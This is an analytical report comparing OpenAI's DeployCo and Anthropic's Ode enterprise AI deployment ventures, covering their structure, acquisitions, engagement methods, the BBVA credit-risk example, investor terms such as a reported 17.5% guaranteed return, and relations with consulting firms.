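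DeployCo is a separate business unit. OpenAI said this would let it find its own pace and way of working, but also described it as "an extension of OpenAI". Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal, called DeployCo a private-equity-backed joint venture in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*. These descriptions are compatible because the partners contribute money and introductions while OpenAI has the final say.

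Arnaud Fournier has been DeployCo's chief technology officer since April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*. The company therefore had a senior manager before either launch.

### What OpenAI's control means for a customer

OpenAI promises customers a "unified experience" whether they deal with OpenAI, DeployCo or both. The practical benefit is that teams working with customers can report problems directly to the people who train the models. Fournier told The Decoder that if a team finds a model is bad at understanding documents, the researchers can get data to improve it.

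OpenAI also promises that DeployCo's engineers will build for models OpenAI has not yet released. Suppose an insurer wants to process claims that run to 300 pages, and the current model can't reliably handle files that long. The engineers could build a system that splits each claim into pieces and combines the answers. If they knew that the next model could read the whole file, they would build something simpler, or at least make the splitting easy to remove. The insurer would avoid paying for a complex system that it would soon have to replace.

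Customers cannot easily judge how much this promise is worth. The insurer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and the model may arrive late, be no better at insurance claims, or cost more. The Decoder pointed out to Fournier that GPT-5.5 cost 49% to 92% more than the model before it, depending on the length of the input. Fournier replied that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen a hundredfold in 18 months, and that part of the team's job was to tell customers when they didn't need the most expensive model. Such advice is useful, but OpenAI has a conflict of interest in giving it because it sells the expensive model.

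Customers may also find it harder to leave. In its launch announcement, OpenAI mentioned only connecting its own models to a customer's systems, whereas Ode's engineers can use a rival's model where Claude falls short. However, OpenAI's product page for Frontier, its platform for running AI agents, shows other companies' agents running beside OpenAI's and offers customers DeployCo engineers to help with setup. A business could therefore keep a rival's agent, but it would be running it on OpenAI's platform.

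Fournier said OpenAI does not train models on customers' data unless they explicitly ask it to, which few do. But OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises* says the company's teams look for patterns that recur across customers and turn them into product features. A bank that pays to work out how AI should check a loan application may therefore be helping OpenAI sell the same method to other banks. OpenAI could do this without copying any customer records, so a bank that objects would need a contract that covers methods as well as data.

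### The engineers OpenAI already had

OpenAI had been doing this kind of work for about two years. Fournier was its first forward deployed engineer and co-founded its in-house team. The team grew from two engineers to 52 in 2025, according to ZenML's *Forward Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Deployments* (2025), and its projects included wealth management at Morgan Stanley, checking semiconductor designs and planning supply chains for the car industry. By August, the team was prominent enough to get its own section in Orosz's guide to the job, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025).

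Fortune (2026) reported in February that these engineers would work alongside McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini, which were training their own consultants on OpenAI's technology. The in-house team later grew to more than 100 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 31 July summarised in Chinese by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. According to the summary, Fournier had led the team for four years, but The Decoder's figure of two years fits ZenML's numbers much better.

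OpenAI kept its in-house team and planned to lend some of its members to DeployCo temporarily while the new company grew. Colin Jarvis, who runs the in-house team, told the newsletter Engineering Leadership that OpenAI wants to keep the team relatively small and use it to gather insights for products and research, while DeployCo expands to serve customers.

OpenAI's job advertisements make the division between its own engineers and DeployCo's look less clear. *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a job in London, describes an in-house engineer who works with the "most strategic customers" and handles everything from the first discussions to the final rollout. *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* shows that OpenAI was still hiring in-house engineers in August to do the same for hospitals and health insurers. DeployCo's engineers do much the same job, so the division is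 about as unclear as the one between Anthropic's own staff and its venture.

A customer may not care whether an engineer works for DeployCo or for OpenAI's in-house team, but DeployCo's investors should, because their stake gives them no share of what the in-house team earns. OpenAI controls both, so it can decide which one gets a valuable customer.

### Tomoro and Northslope

OpenAI could lend DeployCo a limited number of people, so the new company began by buying engineering firms. On launch day, OpenAI said it had agreed to acquire Tomoro, a British firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro's clients included the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games developer Supercell. The firm was a natural fit because it was founded in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Deployment Company to Embed AI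 Engineers*. Fractional AI, by contrast, had been aligned with OpenAI before it joined Ode.

DeployCo did not yet own a working team on launch day. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Tomoro purchase still needed regulatory approval and would probably close "in the coming months", and Tomoro's lawyers at Travers Smith attached a similar condition to their own notice. WinBuzzer (2026) took the company to have a working team at launch because OpenAI had said in the same announcement that the deal would give DeployCo experienced engineers "from day one".

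The purchase had probably closed by late August. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised OpenAI on British competition and foreign investment rules, wrote that the acquisition "brought" the 150 people into DeployCo. The past tense is thin evidence, but the firm was working on the approvals and would have known whether the deal had closed.

On 8 July, OpenAI told Axios that DeployCo had agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. OpenAI did not disclose the price, and this deal also needed regulatory approval. Palantir invented the job of forward deployed engineer, and the deal would bring DeployCo people who had learned it there.

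Northslope's size is less clear. Axios wrote that the deal would expand DeployCo's bench "to hundreds" of engineers. *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026) restated this as Northslope itself adding hundreds. That is unlikely, because Engineering Leadership put what appears to be DeployCo's entire staff at about 200 in roughly September. Subtracting Tomoro's 150 leaves around 50 for Northslope, new hires and anyone on loan from OpenAI. But if the Northslope deal had not closed by then, Northslope's staff would be in addition to the 200.

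Either way, DeployCo was not much bigger than Ode, which had roughly 160 engineers in late August, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's company had far more money, but adding engineers takes time, particularly through acquisitions that regulators have to approve.

### From diagnosis to a working system

An engagement opens with a diagnostic and the choice of workflows. These steps matter because customers often ask for a faster version of an existing process when a different one might help them more.

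They also require the attention of senior people. According to 赵, Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are technically strong but lack direct access to boards and top executives, and can't discuss in depth how to transform a business. OpenAI answered that it regularly talks to boards about AI strategy.

Next the engineers design and build the system. OpenAI says they treat security rules, permissions, compliance and old software as basic constraints from the start. Suppose a retailer wants an agent to check suppliers' invoices. The engineers would let it read the purchasing records but not pay anyone. If an invoice didn't match the order, the agent would send both to a person in accounts.

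The in-house team tests such systems with what ZenML calls "eval-driven development". An eval is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. The engineers gather real examples, agree with the customer's experts on what a good answer looks like, score the system, then change it and score it again. They also add fixed rules in ordinary code, which apply regardless of what the model recommends. At the retailer, a rule might block any agent from approving an invoice above $5,000.

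OpenAI used this approach for the farm-equipment maker John Deere, which wanted AI to give farmers recommendations during the planting season. The engineers reviewed hundreds of real cases with agricultural experts and built custom accuracy tests before improving the model's performance. OpenAI says the result helped farmers cut their chemical use by up to 70%. That figure is the best case, and the reduction on a typical farm may have been much smaller.

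Once the system passes its tests, the engineers put it into daily use. Jarvis said engagements last from several months to several years and teams usually have one to five engineers. If all of DeployCo's roughly 200 people were engineers, it could run 40 to 200 teams at once, so most of the more than 2,000 businesses its partners sponsor would have to wait or find help elsewhere.

OpenAI expects customers to take over some of the work eventually. It says on the Frontier page that DeployCo's engineers establish patterns that a customer's staff "can own and extend over time". Anthropic stressed long-term support instead when it described its venture. The difference may be small in practice, since DeployCo also helps customers run their agents after installation, and a business that has just installed its first agents is unlikely to want the engineers to leave early.

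OpenAI launched DeployCo without disclosing its prices, target industries or first customers, as WinBuzzer noted. In late July the company was still choosing those customers and planned to prioritize businesses with a long relationship with OpenAI. That makes sense for a new company that wants early successes, but these businesses already know how to use OpenAI's models, so success with them would not show whether DeployCo can help a company that has barely started using the models.

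If DeployCo wants to charge for results, as Ode is trying to do, it will have to decide how to measure them. Fournier told The Decoder that the benefits could appear in employees' productivity or in the wider business, but gave no formula for calculating the return on an AI project. Much of the work then going into use had started only six to twelve months earlier. Fournier advised buying a $20 licence for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and trying it. That is reasonable for one programmer, but it won't help a finance director decide whether to pay for several engineers for a year.

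### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The most detailed example of this work comes from BBVA, which used OpenAI's in-house engineers before DeployCo existed. An earlier OpenAI case study describes Credit Analysis Pro, a customised version of ChatGPT that gathered information from various sources for the bank's credit analysts. It was one of more than 2,900 such tools BBVA employees made in five months.

OpenAI's account of its work with BBVA illustrates how the diagnostic stage is meant to work. According to Fournier, the bank originally wanted OpenAI to automate the writing of credit documents, a task it did once a year. OpenAI proposed that the bank assess its credit risk continuously instead. With weekly or daily assessments, BBVA could see much sooner how a war or a blocked shipping route affected the companies that owed it money.

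According to 赵's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation, said the bank's own team had already spent months on a credit-risk application. An OpenAI engineer then showed them a different way to build it, which included a group of AI agents that only reviewed other agents' work. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

Neither account explains exactly how the checking works, but one agent might, for example, read a company's financial statements and write that its debt fell last year. A second agent would receive that sentence and the statements, look up the two debt figures and send the draft back if they didn't support the claim. Checking one claim is often easier than writing a whole analysis, so the second agent can catch mistakes even if it is no more capable than the first.

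Suppose the first agent gives 100 answers and gets 60 right. To reach 80, the checkers must get 20 of the 40 wrong answers corrected without losing any right ones. If they wrongly reject three right answers and the first agent replaces those with wrong ones, the checkers must get 23 of the 40 corrected. Catching errors is harder if the checkers run on the same model as the first agent, because they may misread the same table the same way.

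BBVA's share of errors fell by about half or more, which is a substantial improvement, but the checking agents may not account for all of it. Fournier told The Decoder that OpenAI's system for BBVA had improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5 as the models got better at understanding documents. That was probably the same tool, and if so, some of the gain came from newer models that BBVA might have used without the engineer.

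It is also unclear what the 80% accuracy figure measures. It could be the share of facts the tool copies correctly, the share of risk ratings that match an analyst's, or the share of reports that need no changes. A misspelled company name and a missed default would both count as errors, though the missed default would lose the bank far more money. The reported figures do not include the accuracy of BBVA's human analysts on the same cases, how long they now spend correcting the tool, or what the bank has saved.

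The missing details matter more if BBVA runs the tool as often as OpenAI suggested. If one assessment in five contains a mistake, a bank that assesses 1,000 borrowers once a year has 200 faulty assessments to find. If it assesses them every week, it has 10,400. Many would repeat the same mistake, and the bank might review only borrowers whose rating had changed, but somebody would still have to design and trust that filter.

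BBVA also has an interest in promoting DeployCo. It is a founding partner, and American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI* lists it among the investors, so the bank gains if other companies read about its credit tool and hire OpenAI's engineers. Martínez López's account is still more informative than most customer testimonials, because it includes the admission that the bank's own version was wrong more than 40% of the time.

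## How much money each raised and on what terms

Anthropic's venture raised about $1.5 billion, and DeployCo raised more than $4 billion. Only OpenAI offered its backers a guaranteed minimum return.

### What the headline numbers measure

Investors promised $1.5 billion to Anthropic's venture, which Lichtenberg, relaying the Wall Street Journal, called "committed capital". CRN reported that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in about $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. Those four contributions total about $1.05 billion, leaving about $450 million for the other backers. Chowdhry (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture*, omitted Anthropic from the list and credited Goldman with $300 million, which looks like a garbled account of the same split.

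The plan grew during the spring. In early April, The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to invest $200m in private equity venture* (2026) reported that Anthropic would invest roughly $200 million and that buyout firms would take stakes totalling about $1 billion. Permira was in talks then but is not among the backers the partners named in May.

The $1.5 billion is the sum of the investors' commitments, but some reports mistake it for a valuation. Autobound (2026), a site that tracks company news for salespeople, described Ode in July as "valued at $1.5 billion". The valuation could also be $1.5 billion, because a new company that owns only its investors' cash is worth what they put in, provided they all paid the same price per share. If Anthropic got extra shares in return for its engineers and its name, the company would be worth more on paper. For example, if the other investors' $1.2 billion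 bought only 60% of the company, the whole company would be worth $2 billion, although it would still have only $1.5 billion to spend.

The $10 billion that Bloomberg reported for DeployCo in March is the company's valuation before new investment, and the $14 billion that Axios reported in May includes that investment. Anthropic's $1.5 billion is the cash promised to its venture, so it is not directly comparable to DeployCo's $10 billion valuation.

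### Whether the $4 billion includes OpenAI's own money

In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave the total as "more than $4 billion of initial investment" but did not say who supplied it. Ropes & Gray (2026), the law firm that represented Advent and Bain in the deal, described the total in almost the same words.

Earlier reports counted OpenAI's money separately from the outside investors' money. In April, Quartz (2026), relaying the Financial Times and Reuters, wrote that outside investors would contribute a total of $4 billion. OpenAI would add $500 million at the start and could put in another $1 billion later. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5bn to PE-linked venture* called the investors' $4 billion "additional". On these accounts, DeployCo began with about $4.5 billion and would have $5.5 billion if OpenAI used its whole option.

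The Decoder wrote that OpenAI could add up to $1.5 billion to its first $500 million, but it probably mistook OpenAI's maximum total for the optional part. Quartz and The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* both split the $1.5 billion into $500 million at the start and an optional $1 billion later.

OpenAI's $500 million is probably on top of the $4 billion. But all the detailed reports rely on unnamed people who described a plan, and the final deal may have differed. If OpenAI was counting its own contribution in the $4 billion, outside investors may have supplied closer to $3.5 billion.

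Far more investors contributed than the April reports suggested. Quartz named five firms that would supply the $4 billion, but by the launch there were 19 partners and the total had hardly changed. Brookfield committed $500 million, an eighth of $4 billion, so many of the others must have put in much less. In March, people familiar with the talks had told Reuters that many firms would probably take small stakes with no board seat.

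Goldman Sachs is the only investor that backed both companies, according to Axios. OpenAI did not disclose how much Goldman put into DeployCo. Investing in both means the bank does not have to guess which developer will win, and it suggests that neither developer required exclusivity from every backer. Brookfield executives told shareholders that its deal does not limit the firm's ability to invest in installing other developers' models, and that its portfolio companies will use whatever tools suit them.

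### The guaranteed return

On 23 March, Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering private equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%. Two people familiar with the offer told Reuters that this was well above what preferred equity usually pays. OpenAI was also offering early access to its newest models, protection against losses and priority over other partners when DeployCo paid out. The Next Web reported in April that Anthropic's investors would get ordinary equity "with no floor on returns".

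When DeployCo launched in May, Axios repeated the 17.5% figure and added that OpenAI had capped the investors' profits. OpenAI left both terms out of its announcement.

The best confirmation comes from what Brookfield executives told their shareholders on the record. Brookfield Business Corporation is a listed company through which the public can invest in Brookfield's private equity business. On its *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), three days before DeployCo's launch, chief executive Anuj Ranjan described the investment as "a preferred instrument" with "a minimum return in the high teens". In July, Brookfield Business Corporation (2026) told shareholders that the deal had closed and that its preferred equity carried "an attractive contracted return".

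Suppose an investor puts $100 million into each company and waits five years. If each stake is then worth $20 million, the investor has lost $80 million on Anthropic's venture but could still claim about $224 million from the OpenAI deal, if the guaranteed 17.5% return compounds every year and the guarantor can pay. If each stake is worth $300 million, the guarantee makes no difference. If each is worth $1 billion, the investor keeps all of it in Anthropic's venture but may have to give up some of it in OpenAI's, depending on the cap.

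DeployCo's investors therefore hold something closer to a high-interest loan with a bonus attached than to ordinary shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* similarly called the deal "an income-oriented investment" for the private equity firms.

The potential size of the bonus is unclear. Ranjan told analysts that Brookfield was "retaining meaningful upside", which could be "pretty dramatic" if DeployCo grew. That is hard to reconcile with a tight cap on profits. The cap may be high, or Ranjan may have described a good deal too favorably to people who had helped pay for it.

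The guarantee is also a reason to be wary of the $10 billion valuation. Ordinary shareholders who agree to too high a valuation get too small a share of the company. DeployCo's investors are guaranteed a minimum return whatever the valuation, so it affects them only if DeployCo does well enough to pay more than the minimum, and even then the cap limits the effect. They therefore had less reason than usual to bargain over it. The company they were valuing also had little of its own beyond its connection to OpenAI and an agreement to buy one engineering firm.

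### What the guarantee could cost

The table applies the reported terms to $4 billion over five years, with an illustrative 8% return for comparison. It assumes that the investors put in all the money at the start, all have the same guarantee, and get their $4 billion back at the end.

| How the return works | At 8% | At 17.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid out every year | $320 million a year, then $4 billion | $700 million a year, then $4 billion |
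| Saved up without compounding, paid at the end | $5.6 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Saved up with compounding, paid at the end | $5.88 billion | $8.96 billion |

With compounding, the investors' $4 billion grows to $4.7 billion after one year, and the second year's 17.5% applies to all of that. After five years they can claim about $8.96 billion, roughly $3.1 billion more than they would get at 8%.

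Brookfield's remarks offer a clue about which row is right. Ranjan said the minimum return was above the 15% a year that Brookfield aims for. A return paid only at the end of five years, without compounding, would turn $4 billion into $7.5 billion, which is a compound annual rate of only 13.4%. If Brookfield uses compound annual rates, as is usual in private equity, DeployCo must either pay investors the return as it accrues or let it compound. This inference depends on one investor's comments and on the five-year period being right.

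The five-year figure comes from April reports in Quartz and The Next Web, which relied on the Financial Times' unnamed sources. The Decoder noted that Reuters had been unable to confirm the Financial Times' details. Ropes & Gray called DeployCo a "multi-year" partnership without saying how many years. The exact rate of 17.5% also comes from unnamed sources, although it is consistent with Brookfield's "high teens." No public account of the deal settles whether the return compounds.

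The table may overstate the bill for two reasons. Reuters wrote in March that the terms put investors ahead of other partners in the venture, so some of the 19, perhaps the consultancies, may have weaker terms. The Next Web's May article also said the firms were putting in their $4 billion "across the same five-year window". If they pay in instalments, the return probably applies only to what they have paid so far.

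The guarantee's value also depends on who gave it. Quartz and The Next Web wrote that OpenAI did. Brookfield's executives said "guaranteed" and "contracted" but did not say who would have to pay. If only DeployCo is responsible, the guarantee is worth no more than DeployCo's assets, and the company plans to spend its money on engineers and acquisitions. In a bad year, it could pay investors their return out of the money they had invested.

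DeployCo is unlikely to earn $700 million a year soon. It had about 200 staff in the autumn, so it would need $3.5 million of profit per employee each year, far more than a services business can expect. OpenAI could afford the payments more easily. They would equal about 5% of its 2025 revenue, which Fortune (2026), citing leaked accounts, put at $13.07 billion. But Fortune found the company's costs and losses more worrying than its revenue, and OpenAI's ability to honor a guarantee that falls due around 2031 will depend on its finances at that time.

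### Why OpenAI offered it

OpenAI may have offered the guarantee because it could not attract enough investors without it. Reuters described the guarantee as a sweetener in a contest for the same buyout firms, and Anthropic got Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman to invest without one. The Next Web suggested that Anthropic might be more confident in its venture, or just less willing to subsidise investors' risk.

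The guarantee could just as easily be a sign of confidence. It costs OpenAI nothing if DeployCo earns its investors more than 17.5% a year, so a company that expected to do very well would consider it cheap.

Blackstone also had less need for a guarantee. According to The Next Web, the firm already held about $1 billion of Anthropic shares, more than three times what it was putting into the venture. If the venture loses money but gets hundreds of businesses to use Claude, Blackstone may make up the loss on its Anthropic shares.

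Brookfield's experience seems at first to contradict the idea that demand was weak. The listed company originally expected to supply about $150 million of Brookfield's $500 million. An analyst on Brookfield Business Corporation's *Q2 2026 Results Conference Call & Webcast* (2026) asked why the company had put in only about $100 million and whether it had scaled back. Jaspreet Dehl, the chief financial officer, replied that Brookfield had passed part of the investment on to its institutional partners, whose demand had been "very strong".

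That demand was for an investment with a guaranteed return in the high teens, which would attract many investors, so it doesn't show how many would have bought ordinary shares in DeployCo. Dehl also had an obvious reason to describe a smaller investment as a sign of its popularity.

The other explanation is that OpenAI was paying for speed and control. In return for the guarantee, OpenAI raised more than twice as much money as Anthropic's venture and kept a majority of the company. Quartz reported that OpenAI would also have super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. Ranjan said Brookfield had only "standard minority governance". Anthropic's partners took more risk than OpenAI's, but Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman got stakes as large as Anthropic's own, with no reported cap on what they could earn.

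Speed mattered because customers are hard to win back. Matt Kropp, who works on AI at Boston Consulting Group, told Reuters there was "a big race to lock in as much enterprise" business as possible. If he is right, a year's delay could cost OpenAI more than a few hundred million dollars.

OpenAI could also have raised the $4 billion without guaranteeing a return, by selling less than 0.5% of its own shares, if investors had accepted its last valuation of $852 billion. It was probably paying for the investors' connections as well as their cash. A 17.5% return costs $3.1 billion more than an 8% one, or about $1.5 million for each of the roughly 2,000 businesses that DeployCo's partners sponsor. That would be expensive for an introduction to a business, but perhaps reasonable if the business stayed a customer for years.

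The two explanations overlap, since a company in a hurry pays more because waiting for cheaper money is risky. But speed and control better explain the deal as a whole, because OpenAI kept control and capped investors' profits. A company desperate for investors would have found it hard to impose that cap. Knowing whether OpenAI first tried and failed to raise the money without a guarantee would settle the question, but none of the reporting covers that.

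### Why Thoma Bravo declined

Reuters reported in March that at least two private equity firms had declined to join either venture because of concerns about the economics, flexibility and likely profits. One was Thoma Bravo, among the largest buyout firms specialising in software. A person familiar with the decision said that its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, had questioned the ventures' long-term profits and pointed out that many of the firm's companies were already using AI tools.

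Thoma Bravo turned down both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its decision is poor evidence that investors thought OpenAI's venture was the weaker of the two. OpenAI's guaranteed 17.5% return would seem to address a worry about profits, but Reuters did not say whether Thoma Bravo had seen that offer before it decided. The firm may also have doubted the guarantee, or wanted ordinary shares in a business it believed in.

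Other private equity investors told Reuters that large firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without investing. Some thought buyout firms were joining mainly because their own investors wanted to see an AI strategy. They expected the lead partners, who could negotiate board seats and larger stakes, to gain the most, and the other investors to get little more than ordinary customers would.

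Brookfield answered that engineers who can install AI are scarce, while models are not. Ranjan said the investment gave Brookfield's companies access to these engineers, and in July called that talent "quite limited". Dehl said the strategic value of the partnership was a bigger reason for investing than the return. Brookfield and Thoma Bravo may disagree because they own different kinds of companies. Thoma Bravo's software companies employ plenty of engineers, while Brookfield owns businesses such as Clarios, which makes batteries, and might struggle to hire good AI engineers for each of them.

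Ranjan also said Brookfield could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year with AI if it used the technology well. A 17.5% return on its $500 million investment would be $87.5 million a year. But the savings estimate covers AI across Brookfield's business, and a firm might get much of the same saving by hiring DeployCo or a competitor, without owning a stake in DeployCo.

### Whether the ventures improve the developers' accounts

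Two people familiar with the talks gave Reuters another motive, which applies to both developers. If a separate company pays the upfront cost of sending engineers to customers, the developer's accounts may look better just before it goes public.

This works much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Suppose each venture loses $100 million in its first year. Anthropic appears to own about a fifth of its venture, so it would normally report about $20 million of the loss. OpenAI owns most of DeployCo and controls it, so under American accounting rules it would normally have to include all of DeployCo's revenue and costs in its own accounts, then show separately how much of the loss belongs to the other investors. If OpenAI backs the guarantee, it may have to report that obligation too.

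OpenAI could still gain from what Reuters' sources called "clearer segment reporting". If it reported DeployCo's figures separately, shareholders could see how profitable OpenAI's models are, excluding the cost of DeployCo's engineers.

The timing would be consistent with Anthropic using the venture to keep costs out of its results before a share sale. On 1 June, four weeks after unveiling the venture, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale (Anthropic, 2026). But those papers would mostly have covered a period before the venture existed, so any benefit would have appeared only in later accounts. The benefit would also have been small at first. If Ode's roughly 160 engineers cost $500,000 each a year, a deliberately high guess, employing them through Ode would keep about $64 million of the $80 million total out of Anthropic's results, before counting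 any fees from customers. Anthropic had to invest about $300 million in the venture to get that benefit.

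## Which customers each company is for

Anthropic defined its venture's customers by size, while OpenAI defined DeployCo's by the difficulty of their problems. When the venture launched, Anthropic named community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as companies that could gain from AI but lack the staff to build and run advanced systems. Consulting firms would continue to lead this work at the largest companies. OpenAI said DeployCo would send engineers to organisations "working on complex problems in demanding environments", a description that could fit an international bank or a 200-person maker of aircraft parts.

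Anthropic's partners own many mid-sized companies, which gave them a practical reason to choose that market. In July, 0100 Conferences, an investor events organiser, relayed a TechCrunch report that Blackstone had conceived the business after struggling to use AI consistently across its own portfolio. Blackstone had found traditional consultancies too broad and small AI specialists hard to scale. This account suits Blackstone, which now has a stake in the business, but a regional health system could easily have the same trouble finding help.

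### How far the difference in size holds

Several of Ode's known customers are much bigger than a community bank. Chamberlain, the garage-door company, expects $500 million a year from one new line of business. In August, Ode bought Casper Studios, a consultancy that had worked for Netflix and Pepsi.

Price may be part of the reason. One Ode project cost a few million dollars, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an article written by AI agents about the same news as The Information's November report. The project was an agent for LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software, and it cut the time to set up a new client from 120 days to 90 or fewer. A $3 million project would take 30% of the annual profit of a community bank that earns $10 million a year, and few boards would approve that for an agent that saves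 a month on client setup.

DeployCo seems to be starting with large organisations. It planned to prioritise OpenAI's long-standing clients, and the engineers it gained with Tomoro had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. But private equity firms own few companies as big as Tesco, so most of the businesses DeployCo's investors can introduce are probably closer to the size Anthropic had in mind. If both companies pursue the customers their investors introduce, they will often compete for the same kind of customer.

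### Hundreds of companies against 2,000

Anthropic's investors have a network of "hundreds of companies", according to the joint press release, which GIC (2026) also published. OpenAI gave a figure of more than 2,000 businesses for DeployCo's partners, and added that the consultancies and systems integrators among them work with "many thousands more".

The gap between the two figures is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI's 2,000 businesses average about 105 for each of its 19 partners. Anthropic's venture has eight outside investors, and at the same rate they would bring 840 companies, which is still "hundreds". Goldman Sachs invested in both ventures, so its portfolio companies presumably count towards both figures. The "many thousands more" are mostly clients of consultancies, which can recommend DeployCo but don't own the clients.

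Neither company has enough engineers to follow up on all the introductions it already has. Ode was working with only several dozen businesses in November, according to Le Fil IA. OpenAI's longer list of introductions will matter more if DeployCo can hire engineers, or acquire firms that employ them, faster than Ode can.

Both companies also want customers that their investors don't own. According to the joint press release, the venture's first customers would include independent companies as well as portfolio companies, and Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, spoke of businesses "in our portfolio and beyond". By August, according to Parekh, Ode planned to sell far beyond the private equity world, and its chief executive called the customer pipeline immense.

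The customers that Ode or the press had named by then suggest it had not yet moved far beyond its investors' own companies. Chamberlain belongs to Blackstone, which also bought Sphera in 2021 and invested in the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman in 2025. Hellman & Friedman invested in Baker Tilly, also an accounting firm, in 2024. LogicGate may be an exception. Ode's full client list could differ, since investors are likely to show reporters their own companies first.

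OpenAI began in much the same way. CRN, citing OpenAI, reported that the private equity firms behind DeployCo can use their portfolio companies for early AI projects. OpenAI's most detailed success story comes from BBVA, which is also an investor.

### Consulting firms as partners

Anthropic needs the consulting firms because it cannot install Claude everywhere itself. In March 2026 it announced the Claude Partner Network, a programme for firms that do this installation work, including Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Anthropic put in an initial $100 million and set up a certification for their staff. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in May that demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". The new venture also joined the network.

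On paper, then, a bank with 40 branches would go to Ode and one with 4,000 to Accenture. But Lichtenberg wrote that the venture put Anthropic in direct competition with the largest consultancies and offered private equity firms an alternative to the "Big Three" (McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain) at what was probably a fraction of the cost. He gave no prices. LogicGate's bill of a few million dollars is not obviously cheap, but Lichtenberg is right that private equity firms are valuable clients for consultancies, and Ode's owners now have a reason to send some of their consulting work elsewhere.

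OpenAI's arrangements are more complicated. In February, it made agreements called Frontier Alliances with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Accenture and Capgemini. In May, McKinsey and Capgemini also became investors in DeployCo, together with Bain & Company. In June, OpenAI opened a wider programme, the OpenAI Partner Network, with $150 million and a goal of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year.

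That goal amounts to 1,500 consultants for each of DeployCo's roughly 200 staff. Certification won't make those consultants engineers, and even if OpenAI spent the whole $150 million on training, that would be only $500 per person, so the consultancies would have to pay for most of the training themselves. Still, OpenAI evidently expects other firms to do most of the installing. DeployCo can take the hardest jobs, or the ones from which OpenAI can learn the most.

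In July OpenAI made the accounting and consulting firm KPMG an "Elite Partner", the top tier of the programme. Colleen Kapase, OpenAI's head of partnerships, told Fortune (2026) that this tier was for a "limited group of global partners". OpenAI had already hired KPMG to build an internal system for managing its supply chain. KPMG now sells that kind of system to others, so the job served partly as a demonstration. But OpenAI paid KPMG to redesign one of its business processes even though it had its own forward deployed engineers, which is fairly good evidence that consulting firms can be useful even to companies with such engineers.

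Smaller firms have a less secure position because the company whose models they install may come to own one of their rivals. Kapase said in CRN's *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* that AI specialists with 100 to 150 people had as much of a place in the network as the large firms. Tomoro was about that size when OpenAI agreed to buy it. Casper Studios had been an official Anthropic partner for about two months when Ode bought it.

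### Why consultancies invested in a competitor

Axios offered two interpretations of the investment by Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. The generous one was that the three firms would learn more about what OpenAI's models can do and what was coming next, and could share this with clients. The cynical one was that OpenAI had persuaded them "to help fund their own disintermediation", meaning that they would be paying to build a company that lets their clients deal directly with OpenAI and stop hiring consultants.

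The generous interpretation is reasonable, but it does not explain why they needed to buy shares. BCG trains its consultants on OpenAI's technology and is not among the investors OpenAI named, yet Kapase told CRN that McKinsey, BCG and Bain were all "getting deep with us". If BCG can get close to OpenAI without investing, McKinsey presumably could too. (OpenAI left four of its 19 partners unnamed, so BCG may have invested quietly.)

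Brookfield alone put in $500 million, and OpenAI would very likely have launched DeployCo without any consultancy's money, so the cynical interpretation overstates how much OpenAI needed the consultancies. McKinsey could not have prevented the competition by staying out. By investing, it gets a share of the profit if DeployCo succeeds, and it may get a chance to be the firm DeployCo calls when a customer needs advice as well as software. The investments look like inexpensive insurance, though none of the three consultancies has disclosed the size of its stake, and a small one would not make up for losing many clients.

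The consultancies are also betting that part of their work is hard to replace. Vikas Taneja, who runs BCG's partnerships, said that consultants' main strength is helping companies with wider organisational problems such as change management, according to 赵's summary of the Wall Street Journal. For example, a hospital's billing tool may have no technical faults and still fail because the department heads can't agree on who should use it. But OpenAI said in its announcement that its private equity investors also have long experience of change management, so the consultancies face competition for this work.

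Russell Goodenough, who leads AI work in Britain and Australia for the Canadian technology services firm CGI, gave CRN a broader case for established firms. He said CGI brings the trust and security that large companies need before they rely on AI, and that its knowledge of their existing systems can help them avoid expensive, inefficient migrations and dependence on one supplier. He wants CGI to be the first to use AI to replace an enterprise resource planning system, the software that handles a large company's accounts, purchasing and stock. Goodenough wants to prove that this can be done dependably, "not just practiced at a hackathon." A mistake could stop a manufacturer from paying its suppliers.

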